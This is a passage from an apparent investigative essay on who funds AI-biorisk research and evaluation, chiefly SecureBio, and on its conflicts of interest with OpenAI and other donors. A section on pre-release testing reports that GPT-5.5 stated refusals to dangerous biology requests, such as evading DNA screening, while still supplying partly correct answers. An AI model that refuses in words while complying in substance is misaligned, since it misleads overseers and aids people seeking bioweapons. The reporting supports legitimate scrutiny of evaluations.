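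Open Philanthropy seems to select people who already share its concerns. Esvelt was calling for safeguards on gene drives years before his first grant from it, and in 2022, before either chatbot study, he published his prediction that thousands of people would be able to release pandemics. In an August 2022 document about the fellowship that became Horizon's, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued "ideological diversity".

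Montague's paper shows that the selection is not complete. Steph Batalis works at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which in 2023 got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* she cautioned that people with the skills to make a bioweapon do not necessarily want to use one. Still, selection can bias a body of research even when every researcher in it is honest. People who expect to find a danger may design exercises that reveal it and see less need for a control group.

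Esvelt and his collaborators also had their own interest in what they recommended. Soice and colleagues called for outside specialists in catastrophic biological risk to test models, which SecureBio's AI division later took up, and for cryptographic DNA screening, which SecureDNA offers. Both organizations are nonprofits, and the authors listed their affiliations with them. But they would have had the same interests with any other funder.

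Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins centre had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic risks, explicitly to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre said that its work on large-scale threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study existential risks. Both accounts could be true, because a centre that had always studied large outbreaks could still focus on them more once a donor was paying for it. Several other critics in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* spoke only anonymously because they feared losing funding from groups linked to effective altruism. Readers cannot check their accounts, but their fear is a sign of how much the field depended on a few donors.

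Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that people had derided its pandemic work as speculative until COVID-19 arrived, and that the organization then wished it had done more sooner. He argued that data on catastrophes are scarce because the catastrophes have not happened yet. COVID-19 made a global biological catastrophe look less remote than it had in Lentzos's article a year earlier, but it provides much less evidence about the chance of a deliberate attack, with or without AI.

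The grantees do cite one another. The Centre for the Governance of AI had received at least $5 million from Open Philanthropy, and its policy paper cited the classroom exercise twice. The hackathon paper then cited both the policy paper and the exercise. Researchers in any small field cite one another, and a citation need not mean agreement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, also cited the classroom exercise.

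Later citations of this research left out caveats. To support the claim that advanced models could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to obtain, the policy paper also cited an overview of AI and biological misuse whose author had a $77,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. The overview had left open how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching such things. The Center for AI Safety, another grantee, cited the classroom exercise as evidence that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. But the students had only received links to existing protocols, and had not had time to ask a chatbot to take them through one.

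1a3orn overreached in places too. The essay treated the policy paper as representative because people in AI policy had praised it, but the four people it pointed to were all co-authors. The paper also did not call for a ban on existing open models, and it stated in a footnote that it was not claiming these were already too risky. 1a3orn later agreed that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models.

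The suggestion in some coverage that Open Philanthropy was also hiding its role is hard to support for Esvelt's work. Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's first report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". But Open Philanthropy had published its grants, and the hackathon paper named it, although the classroom paper named no funder. In November 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander listed SecureDNA among effective altruism's achievements in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, citing in a footnote that Open Philanthropy was its "first-listed funder" and that Esvelt had spoken at effective altruism conferences.

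### Newer evidence

The 2023 studies tested models that are now long out of date. In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial of the kind the critics had wanted. It gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some novices could use chatbots and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the chatbot group completed the core tasks, against about 7% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible, and newer models may give a larger one. Like RAND's exercise, the trial found much less benefit than the studies without a comparison group had suggested.

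In April 2026, The New York Times published transcripts of chatbot conversations from Esvelt and others. AI companies answered that such output does not enable real harm. Raji had made much the same objection in 2023, when the models were far weaker. An expert can judge from a transcript whether a model's alarming text is correct, but not whether a novice could act on it or how far the novice would have got without the model.

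The Hewlett Foundation, whose money does not come from Moskovitz and Tuna, gave the University of Virginia $3.4 million in 2026 to test whether models' scores on biology benchmarks track ability in the laboratory. The result matters a good deal to SecureBio, because its Virology Capabilities Test measures what models know, while AI companies and governments care about the test mainly as a sign of what people could do with the models' help.

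## AI companies, governments and the OpenAI Foundation as funders, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 SecureBio had enough money to run its AI team for only a few more months. By 2026 the team was earning income from the companies whose models it tests and from US and European authorities. In August 2026 SecureBio announced $17.2 million for its other division, Detection, from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

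### Payments from AI companies and governments

AI companies pay SecureBio to evaluate models before release, and several also license its tests, which Mueller and Donoughe describe as a more durable source of income. In 2025 SecureBio's team also supplied developers with datasets and lists of dangerous topics for filtering training data. SecureBio can therefore end up testing models that it helped to make safe. Accounting rules restrict auditors from checking their own work because of the same conflict of interest.

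Developers also give money through the AI Safety Fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, now runs. The fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn. According to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, so OpenAI and Anthropic helped pay for a test that SecureBio uses to evaluate their models. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists another grant to SecureBio, for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Eleven recipients shared just over $5 million in that round, an average of roughly half a million dollars each. A shared fund gives each company less influence over a recipient, but all four would benefit from tests that make AI look safe.

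The forum also helped to fund a laboratory trial comparing novices with and without AI, apparently the Active Site trial that found little benefit from chatbots. Anyone who distrusts alarming studies because Open Philanthropy paid for them has as much reason to distrust this reassuring one. The trial's randomised design is a better reason to trust it than who funded it.

Public funding has been modest. In August 2025 the US standards agency NIST, which Esvelt and his colleagues had advised in 2024, signed a basic ordering agreement with SecureBio on assessing AI's chemical and biological capabilities. Such an agreement sets the terms for future orders but does not oblige the government to place any. Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* lists a ceiling of $3 million, of which NIST had committed $331,800. By June 2026 SecureBio had finished a benchmark for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation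 (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. The benchmark uses unpublished biological data to test for abilities beyond those of human experts.

In February SecureBio (2026) announced that it had a share in a three-year European Commission contract to develop biological tests for use under the EU's AI Act. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium, which will also model possible threats and assess advanced AI systems, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, an appeal for applicants, valued this part of the tender at €1.8 million. SecureBio shares the work with at least five other organisations, so it will probably get a few hundred thousand euros.

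SecureBio has also received money from Anthropic employees. It evaluates Anthropic's models, and employees who own shares in the company have a financial interest in how those models are received.

### What the $17.2 million buys

The OpenAI Foundation's grant is mainly for speeding up SecureBio's testing, which takes fourteen days from collecting a sample to having results that someone can act on. SecureBio wants to cut that to three days. If infections double every three or four days, a warning eleven days sooner would come when the outbreak is about a tenth of the size.

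SecureBio expects most of the time savings to come from transporting samples faster, automating their preparation and renting more computing power when needed. Three days looks achievable. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*, a newsletter for biosecurity organisations, reported that the team's best time was already seven days (Tessa and Anemone, 2026).

SecureBio also plans to raise its average output to 80 billion read pairs a week. A read pair is the sequence from both ends of one fragment of genetic material. The laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because supplies are expensive, especially flow cells, the components in which sequencing takes place. Much of the grant will presumably pay for supplies. The plan also includes collecting nasal swabs in three more cities, checking that the system does not miss whole classes of virus, and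 hiring consultants to look for gaps an attacker could exploit.

The grant gives one SecureBio division, for about a year's work, four times the $4.3 million that the whole organisation spent in 2024. SecureBio had already grown a good deal by 2026, so this comparison somewhat overstates the increase. The grant is also larger than the total of all the awards that Open Philanthropy itemised for SecureBio and Esvelt's MIT laboratory through March 2025, about $15.3 million.

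### How the grant came about

Jeff Kaufman, who leads Detection, began talks in May 2025 with Yonadav Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Kaufman's team mostly responded that OpenAI could start by not making models that help people create pandemics. Kaufman thought this was fair, but he expected other companies to push ahead even if OpenAI stopped, so the world would need better defences either way. Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Shavit and Zaremba later moved from the company to the foundation and continued the talks there.

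The foundation was preparing to give away far more than it had before. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, announced that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, partly on biosecurity, and put Zaremba in charge of the programme that covers it. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants from this programme. He argued that attackers could use AI to create many kinds of biological threat, so the foundation would favour defences that work against any pathogen. Detection's sequencing closely fits that description.

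Some people in philanthropy doubted that the foundation was independent of the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported in January 2026 that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved OpenAI's restructuring while acknowledging concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence.

OpenAI itself supports SecureDNA in a smaller way, by covering the cost of access to its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, through a biodefence programme. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists SecureDNA, which uses the model in DNA screening, among the programme's early partners.

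### The conflict of interest

SecureBio AI tests OpenAI's models and publishes what it finds. A damaging report could drive away OpenAI's customers or delay a release, and so reduce the value of the foundation's stake in the company, which is its endowment. The foundation and the company have almost identical boards, so the people ultimately responsible for the foundation's grants are also responsible for the company's success. SecureBio's Detection team has money for about a year and will probably want more. SecureBio as a whole therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if nobody there asks for anything, and its AI staff know that their colleagues' budget may depend on it. Kaufman worries that the evaluators might slowly become more generous without noticing.

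SecureBio and the foundation agreed on several protections. SecureBio keeps the grant in a separate account and may spend it only on Detection. The foundation has no say over what anyone at SecureBio publishes. The AI team has its own leadership and budget, and Detection staff do not review the AI team's reports before publication. According to Kaufman, the foundation required that the grant be spent only on Detection, and Shavit wanted to check that SecureBio's policies were strong enough.

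These measures prevent direct interference, but the divisions still share an executive director, a board and a pool of unrestricted money, including the general support grant from Open Philanthropy. Even with a separate account, if the foundation pays for Detection, SecureBio can spend more of its other money on AI. If the foundation later stops, Detection will need some of that money back.

OpenAI's money could make SecureBio's reports too lenient, but the need to raise funds could just as easily make them too harsh, because alarming results from one division help the other raise money from any donor. SecureBio's grant announcement explains why Detection needs the money by citing the AI team's finding that the best models now outscore every expert the team has tested.

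### The rules at SecureBio and Apollo Research

SecureBio takes money from some companies to cover the cost of evaluations and does others without payment. It promises never to accept funding that depends on the results and to disclose in every public report whether it received funding. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio also promises to disclose other conflicts of interest, which a separate policy covers in full.

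These rules mainly cover payment for a particular evaluation, but they also bar AI developers from having "organizational or financial control" over the research. A large grant to another division of SecureBio doesn't give OpenAI that control, but it can still make SecureBio reluctant to offend OpenAI.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers or users, has a stricter rule. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) allows Apollo to charge a fair market price for evaluations, as long as the price does not depend on the outcome. But Apollo refuses any other grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff out of an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

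Apollo's rule might not cover the OpenAI Foundation if read literally, because the Foundation is legally separate from the company. The rule's purpose clearly does cover it, since a grant from a company's part-owner creates much the same temptation as one from the company. Apollo is not entirely free of AI company money itself. It was among the eleven recipients in the same AI Safety Fund round as SecureBio, and OpenAI and Anthropic both contributed to that fund. Apollo also has less to lose from a strict rule, since it does not run a costly outbreak-detection system alongside its AI work.

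### What the GPT-5.5 report can show

Kaufman's main evidence that the AI team is independent comes from April 2026, when the team evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team's leaders knew that he and the foundation had been discussing the grant for months, and that it looked promising but was still undecided. OpenAI was also paying the costs of the evaluation. The team still published its concerns while the grant was pending.

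SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 for a week, with OpenAI's separate filter for biological content switched off. The model scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, better than every human expert who had taken it. The worst finding was that the model would sometimes decline a dangerous request, suggest a more innocent alternative, and then work on the alternative in a way that also answered the original request. On one protein-design task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks for its answers. In a test on evading DNA screening, it refused fully or partly in 23% of attempts, but even then it usually submitted a partly correct answer.

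Kaufman described the safeguards on these benchmarks as illusory, but the report as a whole is milder. Three biologists who spent about 22 hours talking to the model found its refusals "relatively robust" and thought they probably limited the help it could give to novices, though experts might still benefit. The report's opening summary mentions that rewording a request could weaken a refusal, but leaves out the finding on which Kaufman relies most, that refusals sometimes contained the answer. The omission may be an ordinary editorial choice, particularly as customers would use the model with the filter on.

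The report is good evidence that a pending grant did not stop SecureBio from publishing something unwelcome. It is much weaker evidence against the slow drift that worries Kaufman, because nobody can compare it with what the same team would have written with no grant at stake. It is also a single case, chosen by the person defending the grant, so it is a poor guide to later ones. SecureBio published it before the money arrived, and a team may find it easier to risk a grant that its colleagues are still hoping for than one that already pays their salaries.

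SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* supports the same conclusion. It found that the model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. For this evaluation, OpenAI gave SecureBio a version with its learned refusals removed as well as its filter, which lets testers see more of what a model can do. OpenAI evidently had not restricted SecureBio's access to punish it for the GPT-5.5 report. In the summary of the new report, SecureBio thanks OpenAI's safety team and says it expects the results to help the company reduce risks, but it does not hide the poor score.

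Comparing SecureBio's findings with those of other evaluators would be a better test of the grant's influence than looking for reports critical of OpenAI. If SecureBio began to rate OpenAI's models as safer than other evaluators did, readers would have reason to suspect that the grant had affected its judgment. Such comparisons are already possible to some extent, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* safety document has separate sections on evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI. However, CAISI isn't fully independent of SecureBio, because it commissioned a benchmark from SecureBio.

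### Objections to the grant

One critic, replying to Kaufman online, argued that the grant would give OpenAI licence to keep improving its models' abilities in biology. The critic considered OpenAI reckless, citing its handling of an incident in which its AI attacked the company Hugging Face. In the critic's view, a promise from Kaufman to be accountable, or even to resign, would not help much, since SecureBio could replace him with someone less scrupulous. The critic also thought that a foundation serious about SecureBio's independence would have given it several years of funding at once.

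Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless. He did not see how the grant would make it more reckless, because competition and commercial pressure already push the company much harder than any grant could, or how turning the money down would slow it. He conceded that asking for only one year of funding might have been a mistake. The one-year term is probably the easiest of the critic's points to act on. A multi-year grant would let Detection wait longer before having to ask OpenAI's foundation for more money.

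Kaufman's largest worry about the grant itself was that OpenAI could point to it as proof that it takes biological risks seriously, and so escape pressure for costlier measures that would do more good. He asked people not to accept that excuse, but he cannot stop OpenAI from using it. Detection is useful to the public whatever OpenAI's motives are, which makes the grant easier to defend than a payment for a favourable evaluation, but also better publicity.

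On evaluations in general, Kaufman worries far more about access than about the grant. AI companies decide who may test an unreleased model, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, so an evaluator who is too critical may not get the next model. He would like governments to require companies to give evaluators access and to set rules on which payments are acceptable, though he doubts that such rules would forbid this grant. That is debatable, since Apollo's rule suggests that at least one evaluator would want a stricter standard.

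### How much money has no tie to an AI company?

The critic also asked whether SecureBio could have found the money elsewhere. Kaufman estimated that refusing only money linked to OpenAI would have delayed Detection's work by about six months. He thought refusing money linked to any AI company would have made fundraising extremely hard, and Detection would probably have had to shrink or do work it considered less valuable. By money linked to AI companies, he mainly meant money from Anthropic's employees, but he thought Coefficient Giving's money probably counted too.

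Coefficient Giving's ties to AI companies go back to 2017. That year, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit. Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's grant announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later left to start Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky, who had since married Daniela and left Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement. Tallinn, the donor behind the SecureDNA recommendation, led that round.

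These ties are looser than the OpenAI Foundation's ties to OpenAI. Moskovitz was rich long before he invested in Anthropic, so Coefficient Giving does not depend on Anthropic for its money the way the foundation depends on OpenAI. But going back to its old funder would not have solved SecureBio's problem, because readers would then have had more reason to watch how it treats Anthropic, even if they had less reason to watch how it treats OpenAI.
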